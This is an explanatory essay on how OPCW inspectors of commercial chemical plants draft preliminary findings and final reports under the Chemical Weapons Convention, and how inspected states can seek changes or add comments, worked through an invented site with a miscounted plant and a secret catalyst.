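# Preliminary Findings and the Inspected State's Comments on Chemical Weapons Inspection Reports, and What They Suggest for AI Inspections

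## From the end of an inspection to the final report

The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty that took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty, partly by sending inspectors to commercial chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons there. The inspectors hand over written preliminary findings before they leave. A final report follows, and the government of the inspected state may attach comments to it.

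An international organisation learns from these documents what goes on inside a private company, and some of that information may be worth money to a competitor. An inspectorate for AI companies would have the same problem. No such inspectorate exists, but governments have worked with the chemical procedure for almost thirty years.

All member governments meet as the Conference of the States Parties, which approves the OPCW's budget and the number of industry inspections. The Executive Council, a smaller body of elected member states, hears concerns about compliance. The permanent staff, including the inspectors, make up the Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat), led by the Director-General. Chemical companies have no seat in these bodies and deal with their own governments, each through an office called the National Authority. The British National Authority collects information from about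 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), and sends the resulting declarations to the OPCW.

### Routine inspections of chemical plants

An inspector at a commercial plant mostly checks a declaration against what is actually there. The Convention sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry handles in bulk. Governments must also declare larger sites that make only unscheduled organic chemicals, because the same equipment could produce something toxic. The OPCW calls these sites "other chemical production facilities".

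They now account for most industry inspections. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections across 39 states in 2025, 130 of them at such facilities. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in its budget decision, with about €33 million for all verification in 2026. In March 2026, the Director-General warned that the year's plan might not be feasible because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several states.

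Part IX of the Verification Annex in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets the rules for these sites. A site qualifies for inspection if it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year, or if one of its plants made more than 200 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The Secretariat picks sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. No site receives more than two of these inspections a year. Each state also has a combined yearly limit for these sites and Schedule 3 sites, which is three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it has declared in the two categories, or 20 inspections if that is lower. A state with 100 such sites could therefore receive at most eight.

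The government gets at least 120 hours' notice, and the inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors check that activities match the declaration and that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, above all that nobody is producing one.

What happens during the inspection affects what the final report contains. The team works under a mandate, the Director-General's written instructions for that inspection, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* forbids it to go beyond them. Company staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours, then show them round and open the production records. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK government's guide for companies facing inspection, advises them to take the briefing seriously because the team arrives knowing little or nothing about the site's manufacturing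 processes, which declarations do not cover. A good deal of the technical detail in the final report therefore comes from what the company's own staff tell the inspectors.

Companies can withhold some information from inspectors. The UK government describes several ways of managing access, such as covering equipment unrelated to the inspection, clearing papers from offices and logging off computers. It advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

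A member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at 12 hours' notice. This is a stronger instrument than a routine inspection, but no government had ever used it when the UK government wrote its guide. Everything here concerns routine inspections.

### An invented site

As a running example, suppose a company makes organic chemicals, none of them on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, at a site that its government has declared as containing three plants. The OPCW uses "plant" for a fairly self-contained building or area with its own production equipment, and "plant site" for the whole works. The inspectors count four plants and find no sign of a Schedule 1 chemical. Their draft findings record the fourth plant and describe the process in one of the others, naming a catalyst that the company regards as secret. The inspection ends on Tuesday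 3 March 2026 at 17:00.

The miscount is an ordinary problem. A declaration need give only the approximate number of plants, and a company could easily count two neighbouring buildings as one. The UK government lists the number of plants among the small differences that inspectors commonly record, and the usual remedy is a corrected figure in the next declaration. Governments must send the OPCW that annual declaration within 90 days of the new year, so if this government has not yet filed, it could correct the number by about the end of March. A fourth plant would be more serious if it makes something the government should have declared but did not.

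The inspectors have described the catalyst correctly, but the company objects that the catalyst's name is about to leave the site in writing. Correcting the facts would not resolve that objection.

### Who is in the room, and what they want

The inspection ends with a meeting between the inspectors, representatives of the inspected state and the people responsible for the site. In Britain, two to four inspectors usually attend, or up to six if they have taken samples. They meet two officials from the National Authority, a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, and the company's staff.

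The team leader has to sign the preliminary findings and must be able to show that the team did what the mandate required. The leader also debriefs supervisors back in The Hague and may change the report afterwards. Leaders presumably want a text that will satisfy readers who never saw the plant. A description of the chemistry helps someone at headquarters see why the inspectors concluded that nobody was making a Schedule 1 chemical. The catalyst's name may have slipped into the draft simply as part of that explanation.

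The National Authority has divided loyalties, and the UK government is fairly open about this. Its officials aim to meet all the inspectors' legitimate requirements while limiting disruption at the site, protecting confidential company information and keeping the team within the bounds of the Convention. Similarly, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention has its escort officers protect the facility's confidential information and clear up doubts and ambiguities during the inspection. Early clarification matters because inspectors must report any question they could not resolve on site, along with any clarification they received. The government, rather than the company, then has to answer for it in The Hague.

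The inspected company wants to protect its secrets and wants the inspectors to leave. In Britain, it can also be prosecuted for keeping inadequate records or not giving inspectors sufficient access. Company staff attend the closing meeting, but the treaty gives the right to comment on the final report to the state, so a company with a complaint needs its government's officials to raise it.

At the invented site, these interests conflict only partly. The officials probably care most about the fourth plant, since the declaration was theirs. The company cares most about the catalyst. The team leader can't leave out the fourth plant, because checking the declaration was one of the two aims of the visit, but could probably leave out the catalyst's name. A deal over the draft is therefore possible, though there is little time to make it.

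### The sequence of deadlines

Paragraphs 60 to 65 of Part II of the Verification Annex set the timetable. It applies to every inspection under the Convention, except where the rules for a particular type of inspection differ. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annex has the same legal force as the treaty's articles, so the deadlines are binding.

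| Step | Limit in the treaty | At the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection ends | None after the end of the inspection period | Tuesday 3 March 2026, 17:00 |
| Closing meeting finishes | 24 hours after the inspection | Wednesday 4 March, 17:00 |
| Inspectors complete the final report | 10 days after the inspection | Friday 13 March |
| Final report and any comments go to the Director-General | 30 days after the inspection | Thursday 2 April |
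| Director-General asks the state for clarification, if necessary | No number of days | No fixed date |
| Director-General informs the Executive Council, if necessary | "Without delay" | No fixed date |

At the closing meeting, the two sides go through the preliminary findings and try to clear up anything ambiguous. The team leader signs the document, and the state's representative countersigns to show that he or she has noted its contents. Within the 24 hours, which end at 17:00 on Wednesday, the inspectors have to draft their findings, let the officials and the company read them, discuss changes and print a final version. Then they must leave the country as soon as possible.

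The inspectors then produce the final report, which under paragraph 62 of the OPCW's text may "only contain facts relevant to compliance with this Convention", within the limits of the mandate. It also covers how well the state cooperated, and an inspector whose observations differ may attach them separately. The report stays confidential. The inspectors must submit it to the inspected state immediately, and the state may immediately add written comments, which go to the Director-General with the report.

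All three numbered limits run from the end of the inspection. If the state agrees to extend the inspection by a few hours, the deadline for the closing meeting moves later by the same amount, and an extension past midnight moves the other two deadlines a day later. Nothing in these paragraphs pauses the deadlines while the two sides argue over the wording of the draft.

The treaty is less exact about how long the state has to comment. Paragraph 63 uses the word "immediately", yet the report need not reach the Director-General until day 30. If the invented state received its copy on 13 March, the day the inspectors must finish it, it would have 20 days before 2 April. In practice the copy may come a little later. The UK government tells companies to expect the final report within about two weeks of the inspection, which here would mean 17 March and leave 16 days. That is much more time than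 the single day allowed for the preliminary findings, but by then the inspectors are back in The Hague and the company can no longer show them things at the plant.

The Secretariat hears of problems before the thirty days are up. If the inspectors cannot clear up an ambiguity during the inspection, they must notify the Secretariat at once. British companies must provide a line for the team to send a situation report to headquarters at the end of each day, and the team leader is debriefed before the final report goes out. In the invented example, officials in The Hague could have known about the fourth plant for a month by the time the state's comments arrive.

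For most inspections, the process ends with the final report. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reported to Parliament that all five of Britain's OPCW inspections in 2025, three of them at sites making organic chemicals, ended with no unresolved issues. If the final report contains uncertainties, or if the National Authority's cooperation fell short of the required standard, the Director-General must ask the state for clarification. If the uncertainties remain, or if the facts suggest a breach of the Convention, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council.

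## What the preliminary findings contain and what the signature means

All the later steps build on the document that the inspectors hand over at the plant. Paragraph 60 of the Verification Annex covers this document in five sentences, which set the 24-hour limit and require a meeting, a standard form, a list of material leaving the site and two signatures.

### Paragraph 60, clause by clause

Company staff attend the closing meeting, but under paragraph 60 the inspectors give the written findings only to the state's representatives. A company therefore depends on its government for a copy. In Britain, according to the UK government, the National Authority and the OPCW each keep a signed copy and the company gets another.

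The findings must be in writing and follow "a standardized format". The Secretariat writes a different form for each type of site and circulates the forms to governments. A company can read the blank form long before an inspection and see which boxes might involve a secret.

Along with the findings, the inspectors must supply a list of any samples, copied records and other material they are taking off the site. Other paragraphs of the Chemical Weapons Convention help the state check that list. The state gets a copy of every photograph, may keep part of each sample or take a duplicate, and may ask for copies of the information the Secretariat has gathered about the site. Government or company staff normally take the photographs and samples at the inspectors' request. The US government says this is meant to reduce the opportunities for photographs and samples unconnected with the inspection.

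Before the team leaves, British officials also check that its computer hard drives are blank and that it is taking no documents without the company's full consent. A document can stay at the plant in a container that both sides have sealed, presumably so that inspectors can consult it again without taking it abroad.

At the invented site, the list could well be empty, because the inspectors read the production records in a meeting room and gave them back. The catalyst's name would still leave the site, because it is in the text of the findings and the list covers only what is taken with them.

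### What the countersignature means

Under paragraph 60, the state's representative countersigns the findings "to indicate that he has taken notice of the contents". The OPCW's form has "Notice taken" printed above the line for the representative's signature, and no box for agreeing or disagreeing.

The rest of the treaty supports this narrow reading. The representative "shall" countersign whatever the findings are, so if the signature meant agreement, the state would have to agree with anything an inspector wrote about it. The state also has the right to comment on the final report, which would serve little purpose if its representative had already accepted the same findings at the plant.

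The signature does establish that the government had this text on this date, so it could hardly claim weeks later that the fourth plant surprised it. Both sides also initial every page, which makes it hard to swap one afterwards. The form is in English, so in many countries the representative has to take notice of a text in a foreign language within the 24 hours.

Refusing to sign would be a poor way to protest, because it would breach the treaty's instruction to countersign and leave the findings unchanged. Paragraph 60 has no rule for what happens if a representative refuses. The form's annex headed "Comments from the ISP" (the inspected state) is a better place to object, although paragraph 60 does not mention comments at this stage. At the invented site, an official who thought that two neighbouring buildings were one plant could countersign findings that count four plants and put the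 objection in the annex.

In practice the two sides have often settled the wording before they sign. The UK government says the inspectors issue the final version for signature once everyone has agreed on the draft. The state may therefore fully accept a document it has countersigned, but the signature alone is not evidence that it does.

### The form for organic chemical plants

The form for sites like the invented one appears in the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2015). The Secretariat began using it in January 2015, after member governments had commented, and it replaced a 2011 version. The Secretariat wanted more tables and less narrative so that reports would be shorter and more alike. The OPCW does not seem to have published a newer form for these sites. The UK government's guide, which bears the name of a department created in 2023,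 still reprints the preliminary findings form with trivial differences in wording.

The inspectors begin the form by describing the whole site, giving its owner, location, security features, number of staff, operating hours and main products. They can add a diagram if they think it useful. They then describe each plant, including its reaction type, process, equipment, structure and mode of operation.

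The findings then cover shared facilities, such as warehouses, waste treatment, laboratories and the medical centre. The UK government tells companies to expect inspectors to take an interest in their first aiders' qualifications and the medicines they keep. An unusual stock of antidotes could presumably point to unusual chemicals.

The inspectors explain how the company accounts for its materials and list the records they read in a table, with the name, date and purpose of each. The form does not require them to reproduce the contents, so a spreadsheet showing every batch made in 2025 might appear in the findings as a single line with its title. The table also shows whether each record has left the site or stayed there in a sealed container, and a separate table shows the same for samples. The form has no single page for the list that paragraph 60 requires.

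The inspectors then go through the aims in their mandate. They compare the site with its declaration, give their conclusions on Schedule 1 chemicals, discuss the results of any sampling and recommend changes to future declarations. They then set out the pending issues, which are the points they and the state could not settle on site.

A section on incidents covers anything that affected the inspection, from a safety problem to a faulty printer, along with any equipment that the state refused to admit at the point of entry. The next section describes how well the state cooperated. The treaty lets inspectors use this section to record any refusal to permit an interview or answer a question, and the explanation they received. The US government expects that such a refusal would almost certainly appear in the report. So a company can sometimes keep an answer out of the document, but its refusal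 to answer will probably be recorded.

The annexes contain the names of the inspectors and officials, a timeline, a list of the buildings visited, and details of samples, equipment and interviews. They also include the state's comments.

### "Declared" and "verified"

The most important table in the form has two columns. Under "Declared", the inspectors copy what the government told the OPCW. Under "Verified", they write "as declared" or a correction. For the invented site, the main lines might look like this:

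| Line in the form | Declared | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, address and coordinates | The company's details | As declared |
| Main activities | A product group code | As declared |
| Total production of organic chemicals | A range code | As declared |
| Approximate number of plants | 3 | 4 |
| Plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 0 | As declared |
| More than 200 tonnes of any one such chemical | No | As declared |

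The team leader would add a sentence below the table about the inconsistency, for example that the company had counted two buildings as one plant although each has its own production equipment. Under the heading for further information, the leader would recommend declaring four plants next time. If the company had miscounted, the declared total would already include the fourth plant's output, and the range code would stay the same. If the company had left the plant out, adding its output might move the site into a higher range, and the table would need a second correction.

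Corrections of this sort are very common. For the OPCW's *Refinements in the Conduct of Inspections* (2013), the Secretariat analysed the final reports of all 417 industry inspections in 2010 and 2011, 252 of them at sites making unscheduled organic chemicals. At 197 of these sites, or 78 per cent, the declaration differed in some way from what the inspectors found. The number of plants was wrong at 100 sites, the product group code at 69 and the production range at 43. The figures are old and predate the present form, but they suggest that the invented company made the most common kind of mistake. Only one of the 252 inspections produced an "issue requiring further attention", the less serious of the two labels the Secretariat can give an open point.

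The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), its guide for governments filling in declarations, attributes much of the trouble to the difference between a plant and a unit. A unit is a set of equipment for making, processing or consuming a chemical. A building with several units usually counts as one plant. But a plant can also consist of several connected buildings, so the invented company might be able to argue that its two buildings are one plant. Companies also leave out plants that make hydrocarbons or explosives, wrongly believing that these never count.

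The table limits what the OPCW learns in two ways. First, it uses the phrase "as declared", which confirms a figure without adding a new one. A careful declaration therefore protects the company as well as satisfying the inspectors, because each mistake requires them to record information the OPCW did not already have. In the invented case, the new information is harmless because few competitors would care whether the site has three plants or four.

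The other limit is the use of codes. Product group codes, which the OPCW based on a three-digit classification of traded goods, give the type of product without naming the chemical. Total production is given as a range code. Even a site whose output has dropped below the threshold for declaration can report the code "<B31" instead of a tonnage. For plants making chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the form sorts annual output into four bands: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and above 10,000. The third band gives a plant's output only to within a factor of ten.

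The inspectors see much more than this. The UK government advises companies to have the previous year's production records ready, possibly broken down by month, week or batch. The codes keep those figures out of the comparison table, but the two or three people who check the table can still see them.

### Which parts reveal the most

A competitor would look first at the plant descriptions. The phrase "as declared" does not protect a company there, because declarations do not cover manufacturing processes. The OPCW's *Declaration of "Other Chemical Production Facilities"* (2013), the form governments fill in for each of these sites, covers details such as the site's name, owner, location and product group codes.

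The form has no line for the name of a catalyst, but the name could easily end up in the boxes for "type of reaction", "process description" or technical features, which are all open-ended. The UK government tells companies that inspectors commonly want to know the number and capacity of certain reactors, the temperatures and pressures at which plants run, and whether production is continuous or in batches. If the findings included those details along with the site's operating hours, a competent chemical engineer could probably estimate the site's output far more closely than the range code allows.

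Inspectors may not need so much detail on paper. In the OPCW's review, 12 per cent of the final reports on these sites had little or no description of the chemical processes, yet every inspection team in the period reported that it had met the aims of its mandate. A company could reasonably ask why its catalyst must appear in the findings when other reports left out most or all of the process.

The Secretariat considered the thin descriptions a fault and attributed them largely to its own staff applying definitions and methods differently. It revised the forms partly to make the level of detail more consistent. It also pointed out that showing the absence of a Schedule 1 chemical is harder than showing its presence, because the inspectors have to understand everything that goes on at the site. Headquarters also needs some description of the processes to check the team's conclusion.

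That is a good reason to describe the process but a weaker reason to name the catalyst. The inspectors could record that the plant uses a catalyst, what kind of reaction takes place and why they saw no sign of a Schedule 1 chemical. The same review found that governments already influence the amount of descriptive detail through national laws and the policies of escort officers, including those on confidential business information. Two companies running the same process in different countries might therefore have quite different documents in The Hague.

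The form recommends the tables of plant details but doesn't require them, and it lets the team use a general description where several plants have much in common. The review found that teams kept to their mandate even when a state offered them irrelevant information or access to irrelevant facilities. Paragraph 62 of the treaty limits the final report to facts relevant to compliance, but paragraph 60, on the preliminary findings, has no such wording. The UK government applies the same standard to the preliminary findings anyway, and it would make little sense for inspectors to include a secret there that they would soon have to remove.

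### Exact quantities at Schedule 1 facilities

Range codes suit organic chemical plants because inspectors rarely need an exact tonnage there, but they don't suit the few facilities that governments allow to make Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) include a separate form for these facilities, in use since January 2016. Inspectors use it partly to verify that total production has not exceeded one tonne, so they must report actual quantities.

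The inspectors select containers from the stock, weigh them, subtract the weight of the empty container and compare the result with the facility's records. The form has columns for grams or even milligrams. For each chemical, the inspectors list the opening stock, production, receipts, shipments, consumption and closing stock for each of the previous three years, with declared and verified figures side by side. They also list the main equipment and activities in each room.

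This form also handles material leaving the site more neatly. One annex lists the documents and photographs the team is taking away, and another lists the contents and seal numbers of any sealed container left behind. The signature block is the same, with "Notice taken" above the representative's name, so a government that countersigns exact quantities has accepted no more than one that countersigns range codes.

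### How the final report differs

The final report repeats most of the preliminary findings, including the plant descriptions and the comparison table. The two 2015 forms for organic chemical plants differ mainly in what surrounds them:

| | Preliminary findings | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | None | At the front |
| Open points | One section, "Pending issues" | Two sections, "Issues requiring further attention" and "Uncertainties" |
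| Comments from the state | Annex | Annex |
| Differing observations by inspectors | None | Annex |
| Initials on each page | Team leader and state's representative | Team leader |
| Signatures | Team leader and state's representative | Team leader |
| Printed originals | Two | One |

The inspectors may use the section on pending issues to record an unanswered question, an aim they could not fulfil, a declaration that the state needs to amend, or a point for the next inspection team. The OPCW instructs them to include any proposals, positions and responses from either side, so a government's explanation can appear beside the inspectors' doubt.

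They do not grade these points on the form. The team leader may tell the state's representative orally whether a point looks likely to become an issue requiring further attention or an uncertainty, which is much more serious. The Secretariat classifies the points later, while it prepares the final report. The oral opinion warns the government of what may be coming, but it does not bind the Secretariat. The state's officials would be wise to write it down themselves.

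Inspectors need not list an ordinary correction as a pending issue. If the inspectors at the invented site have walked through the fourth plant and read its production records, the corrected number and the recommendation to declare the plant next time should be enough. If the records are at another office and nobody can produce them before the inspection ends, the inspectors could list the plant as a pending issue, record the company's promise to find the records, and tell the officials whether they expect this to cause trouble. The two sides would then sign on Wednesday without knowing how the Secretariat will classify the issue.

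The state may also first see the summary and the inspectors' differing observations when the final report arrives. The summary covers whether the inspection met its aims, any open points and how well the state cooperated, and a busy reader in The Hague may read little else. In the annex for differing observations, an inspector can record, for instance, that the two neighbouring buildings looked like a single plant. Such a disagreement could help the company, but its officials might not hear of it until the inspectors had gone home.

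The state does not countersign the final report, but it can respond in the report's annex for comments. Neither form includes an instruction for inspectors to copy what the state wrote in the preliminary findings into the final report, so a government that wants its objection to the fourth plant to accompany the final report should submit it again.

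## What the inspected state can change and what it can only comment on

A government that objects to something in an inspection report can propose changes to the draft findings while the inspectors are still at the plant, or ask them to remove a secret unrelated to chemical weapons. It can also write comments, which go to the Director-General with the final report but do not change its text. The government cannot make the inspectors remove a disputed fact if they maintain that it is relevant.

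A company becomes less able to protect its secrets as the inspection goes on. Before the inspectors learn a secret, staff can cover the equipment or decline to answer questions. Once the inspectors know it, officials can argue that it does not belong in the findings. After the team has gone home, the treaty guarantees only the right to comment.

### Changing the draft at the plant

In Britain, the inspectors circulate a draft of their findings, though paragraph 60 does not oblige them to do so or to accept corrections. According to the UK government, officials and company staff check the draft for mistakes and sensitive business information, then suggest amendments to the inspectors.

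An error in the inspectors' findings is easier to correct than confidential information is to remove. If the inspectors have misread a production record, someone can show them the record. But to remove something true that it wants kept confidential, the company has to persuade the inspectors that OPCW staff in The Hague don't need to read it.

Officials may also accept a fact but ask for different wording. At the invented site, "the inspectors found an undeclared plant" and "the company had counted two adjoining buildings as one plant" could describe the same thing, but a hurried reader might take the first as a sign of concealment. If the records support the second version, the team leader can use it without losing anything.

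If the team writes on Tuesday evening and hands over a draft at 9:00 on Wednesday, only eight hours remain before the deadline. Global Affairs Canada tells Canadian companies that a team may split up, with some inspectors checking records and working on the preliminary findings while others inspect the site. That could produce a draft sooner. Officials could also ask to see the plant descriptions first, since those are the most likely to contain a secret.

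States have a firmer right to respond at more sensitive sites. Schedule 2 of the Convention covers chemicals with limited commercial use that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. Many sites that handle these chemicals have a facility agreement, a standing arrangement between the OPCW and the state about inspections of that site. Under the OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 2 Plant Sites* (1998), the inspectors must hand over their written findings early enough for the state to prepare comments before the closing meeting ends. They must then attach the state's written comments to the findings. The two sides can also agree in advance which records the inspectors will routinely see and how to protect the confidential ones.

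*Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for escort officers from India's National Authority (NACWC), explains that organic chemical sites like the invented one have no facility agreements. States with such sites therefore depend on the comments annex in the OPCW's form and on the habits of inspectors and escorts. In India, the inspectors go through the findings with the escorts and the facility's representatives before an escort officer countersigns. The manual lists annexing written comments among the requirements of paragraph 60, although the paragraph doesn't mention it, so Indian officials evidently regard the practice as a right.

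The NACWC also tells escorts to set up a formal process for resolving any ambiguity that touches on a company's confidentiality rules. The Convention and the decisions of its member states guide this process. If the process fails, the ambiguity goes into the report and the two sides take it up later.

### Secrets that have nothing to do with the inspection

The *Policy on Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2017; the Confidentiality Policy), which the Conference of the States Parties adopted, distinguishes between information that the OPCW needs for its work, unrelated information that inspectors learn anyway, and unrelated information that the government withholds. Inspectors may learn unrelated information because a government grants extra access to show that it is complying, or because someone accidentally reveals something. The policy has no fixed list of facts that are always irrelevant, so inspectors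 and officials have to judge each fact in context.

Inspectors must not seek, record or keep confidential information that is irrelevant to compliance. Every team member, especially the leader, is responsible for this. If they record such information by accident, they must not pass it on, even within the team. They must return it to the state or destroy it under the state's supervision.

If a company asks for its catalyst's name to be removed from the draft and the name is irrelevant to the inspection, the team leader has his or her own reason to delete it, because the inspectors should never have included it. The UK government asks companies to give the team access to a shredder, which could destroy the printed draft. A message already sent to headquarters would be harder to recover. Global Affairs Canada warns that neither the company nor the National Authority is allowed to see what is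 in an inspector's fax, even one sent from the company's own machine, so the company might never find out if the inspectors had named the catalyst in a message.

The inspection team has the final say on what is relevant. Under paragraph 11.7 of Part VI of the OPCW's Confidentiality Policy, the OPCW must consult the state fully and confirm to it that the information gathered is relevant to compliance, within the terms of the mandate. If the team still maintains after these consultations that a fact is relevant, the state may not object to its inclusion in the preliminary findings.

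The government can presumably still comment that it considers the fact irrelevant. Paragraph 63 of the treaty gives it a right to comment on the findings, with no exception for facts the inspectors insisted on, and the policy exists to carry out the treaty.

The policy does not define "full consultations". At an organic chemical plant, they have to fit into the 24 hours after the inspection, along with the other work due then. The company can take part, because the policy also calls for the team, the state and the facility to consult on how to treat confidential information. Inspectors have the right to contact headquarters throughout their stay, so a team leader who is unsure about the catalyst could telephone The Hague before deciding.

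Paragraph 11.7 bars objections only to what goes into the preliminary findings, so the government could still object if a secret first appeared in the final report. It could cite the treaty's rule that the final report contains only relevant facts, and paragraph 11.7's provision for consultation after an inspection as well as during it. It is less clear whether headquarters would have to accept the objection.

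#### Information the state has no copy of

Paragraph 11.8 addresses the risk that inspectors might take something without the state's knowledge. They must give the state a list and copies of the material they have gathered. Anything not included is presumed irrelevant, and the inspectors must return or destroy it. They may take material the state considers confidential off the site only if the state consents or has received a copy.

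The rule also covers dust, filters, equipment and clothing, which the OPCW counts as possible sources of information because a laboratory could analyse whatever sticks to them. If the inspectors had walked through the room where the company prepares its catalyst, powder on their overalls might be enough to identify the catalyst. The company could ask them to change clothes, clean their instruments or leave personal belongings outside. If they could not clean an instrument on the spot, the two sides could seal it together and send it to the Secretariat for decontamination or, as a last resort, leave it at the plant. These precautions must not delay the inspection.

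Paragraph 11.8 would not remove the catalyst's name from the signed findings, because the government has a copy of them. It may also encourage inspectors to write more. An inspector who notices something odd but leaves it out of the findings will have trouble raising it in The Hague a week later, when the policy presumes it to be irrelevant. The cautious course is to write down every doubt before leaving, which is hard to reconcile with the duty not to record irrelevant secrets.

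### A catalyst, a customer list and a trace of a Schedule 1 chemical

The examples below show how the relevance test works. Their outcomes are inferences from the rules, because inspection reports are confidential and outsiders cannot see how teams have decided similar cases.

The inspectors should probably remove the catalyst's name, since they can explain their conclusion by describing the reaction and mentioning "a solid catalyst". The officials would do well to suggest that wording instead of just asking for a deletion. Under the policy, inspectors must consider a state's proposals for protecting sensitive information at any stage of the inspection, and a ready-made sentence saves the team leader time.

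The leader might reply that the name helps a specialist at headquarters understand what the equipment can make. That argument would be fair if the same reactor could produce something close to a Schedule 1 chemical with another catalyst, but weak if the rest of the description already made the equipment's capabilities clear. If the leader insisted after full consultation, the name would stay in and the company would have to rely on a high confidentiality classification. The company would have no grounds for asking to remove the name if the catalyst were itself a scheduled chemical.

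The inspectors might come across a customer list while checking the site's output. The UK government tells companies that inspectors will need to see the records behind the declaration, including sales orders, invoices and delivery notes, which contain buyers' names. At the invented site, the inspectors need the total amount produced in 2025 and have no obvious use for the names. The OPCW gives a detailed list of customers, with the quantities sold to each, as an example of commercially sensitive information that inspectors normally need only while on site.

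The findings could therefore record only that the team compared production figures with sales invoices for 2025. The company should still read the table of records carefully, because the OPCW's form includes a document's original name where appropriate, and a spreadsheet named after the company's largest customer would identify that customer.

Part of the same list might be relevant at a Schedule 2 site, where inspectors also check that nobody has diverted the chemical to a prohibited use and compare what the site bought, made and consumed with what it sold. If several tonnes were missing, who received the last few shipments could matter a great deal.

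Suppose, finally, that the inspectors at the invented site find a trace of a Schedule 1 chemical in a sample, and nobody can explain it. This is what they came to look for. The company may believe that the sample was contaminated, but the result is relevant even if the company is right. The OPCW's policy also forbids governments from using confidentiality to conceal a violation.

The company can try to get its explanation into the body of the findings, where readers will see it next to the result. The OPCW's form requires inspectors to report any undeclared scheduled chemical along with "related explanations or recommendations". Inspectors must also report false positives and how they ruled them out, so the company can't have a false alarm deleted, but the findings should show that it was false.

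The inspected state can also ask the inspectors to leave any other chemicals found in the sample out of their report. The OPCW's policy acknowledges that the analysis might reveal ingredients or by-products unrelated to chemical weapons. In a challenge inspection, the state may limit the analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. Officials at a routine inspection could propose limiting the reported result in the same way.

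If the sample goes abroad, the inspected state cannot discuss the result at the plant. At least two laboratories must analyse the sample, and the Secretariat then puts the relevant results in the final report, where the state may see them for the first time. It can have its own part of the sample analysed and comment on any difference, but by then the inspectors have already signed the preliminary findings.

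### What headquarters may change, and how inspectors can disagree

The team leader may still change the text after the debriefing in The Hague, so the UK government tells both the company and its own officials to check the final report against the preliminary findings. Since the main issues should have come up during the inspection, the two documents ought to be consistent.

At the invented site, the company would want to check the description of the process first. The inspectors may have agreed on Wednesday to write "a solid catalyst", but a supervisor may then have asked how they ruled out a particular reaction, and the easiest way to answer would be to put the catalyst's name back. The officials would check what the report says about the fourth plant. If editing had removed the sentence about the two adjoining buildings, the number would still be right but the harmless explanation would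 be gone.

If a fact first appears in the final report and the state never received it in any form at the plant, officials could cite paragraph 11.8 and argue that the inspectors should have treated it as irrelevant. This argument would not work against laboratory results, which the treaty requires the Secretariat to add later, or against a new assessment of facts that were already in the preliminary findings.

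Headquarters and a team leader with strong opinions can both influence the text. The annex for differing observations, which the OPCW also includes in its form for Schedule 1 facilities, gives other inspectors some protection. An inspector who thought the leader had given in too easily over the fourth plant, or had been too strict, could put that on record.

The treaty has no rule on whether a team leader or supervisor can refuse to attach a colleague's view, or on what the Director-General should do with that view. The relevance rule presumably applies to attached views as well. Otherwise, an inspector could restore the catalyst's name in an annex after the leader had agreed to drop it.

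### Commenting on the final report

Paragraph 63 requires the OPCW to annex the government's comments to the final report, so anyone who reads the report in The Hague should also have the comments. The comments don't change the findings, and the paragraph doesn't require the inspectors to answer them. If the inspectors report four plants and the government says there are three, the Director-General receives both numbers.

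The UK government describes a slightly broader practice, in which officials and companies can suggest amendments to the final report as well as comment on it. It says they seldom suggest amendments. They may have resolved most disagreements at the plant by then, and some companies may see little point in arguing with a finished document.

A good comment includes something the reader can check. For the fourth plant, the government could attach a site plan, explain how the company counted its buildings and state that it will correct the declaration. For the catalyst, the government should say that the description contains an irrelevant trade secret and identify the passage by page and line, without repeating the name, which would put the secret in the file twice.

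#### How much say the company gets

The treaty gives this right to the state, so each government decides how to consult the company. The American rules are unusually specific. Under *Post-inspection activities*, in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must forward the final report to the company when it arrives from the OPCW. The company then has at least seven working days to comment, and BIS considers its comments "to the extent possible" when preparing the government's own. BIS also sends the company a letter listing anything that needs follow-up, such as an amended declaration.

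Suppose the invented site were in the United States. If the company received the report on Friday 13 March, its seven working days would start on the Monday and end on Tuesday 24 March. Officials would have nine days left before the report and comments were due with the Director-General on Thursday 2 April, two of them at a weekend. A later arrival would squeeze the officials, because the company's minimum stays the same:

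| Company receives the final report | Its seventh working day | Days left for officials |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 13 March | Tuesday 24 March | 9 |
| Tuesday 17 March | Thursday 26 March | 7 |
| Tuesday 24 March | Thursday 2 April | 0 |

These periods suggest that the US government doesn't take "immediately" in paragraph 63 very literally. They also show that the company can comment only indirectly. It writes to BIS, which decides what to use in the comments the government sends to The Hague. An American company could make a strong case about its catalyst and find at most one cautious sentence about it in the annex.

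American companies also have to speak up earlier. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they are responsible for identifying confidential business information to the host team, so that it can arrange suitable marking and handling if the inspectors see the information. According to BIS, the host team is the group of US officials, led by the Department of Commerce, that accompanies the inspectors. This arrangement makes sense because a visiting official would struggle to tell which of a company's catalysts are secret.

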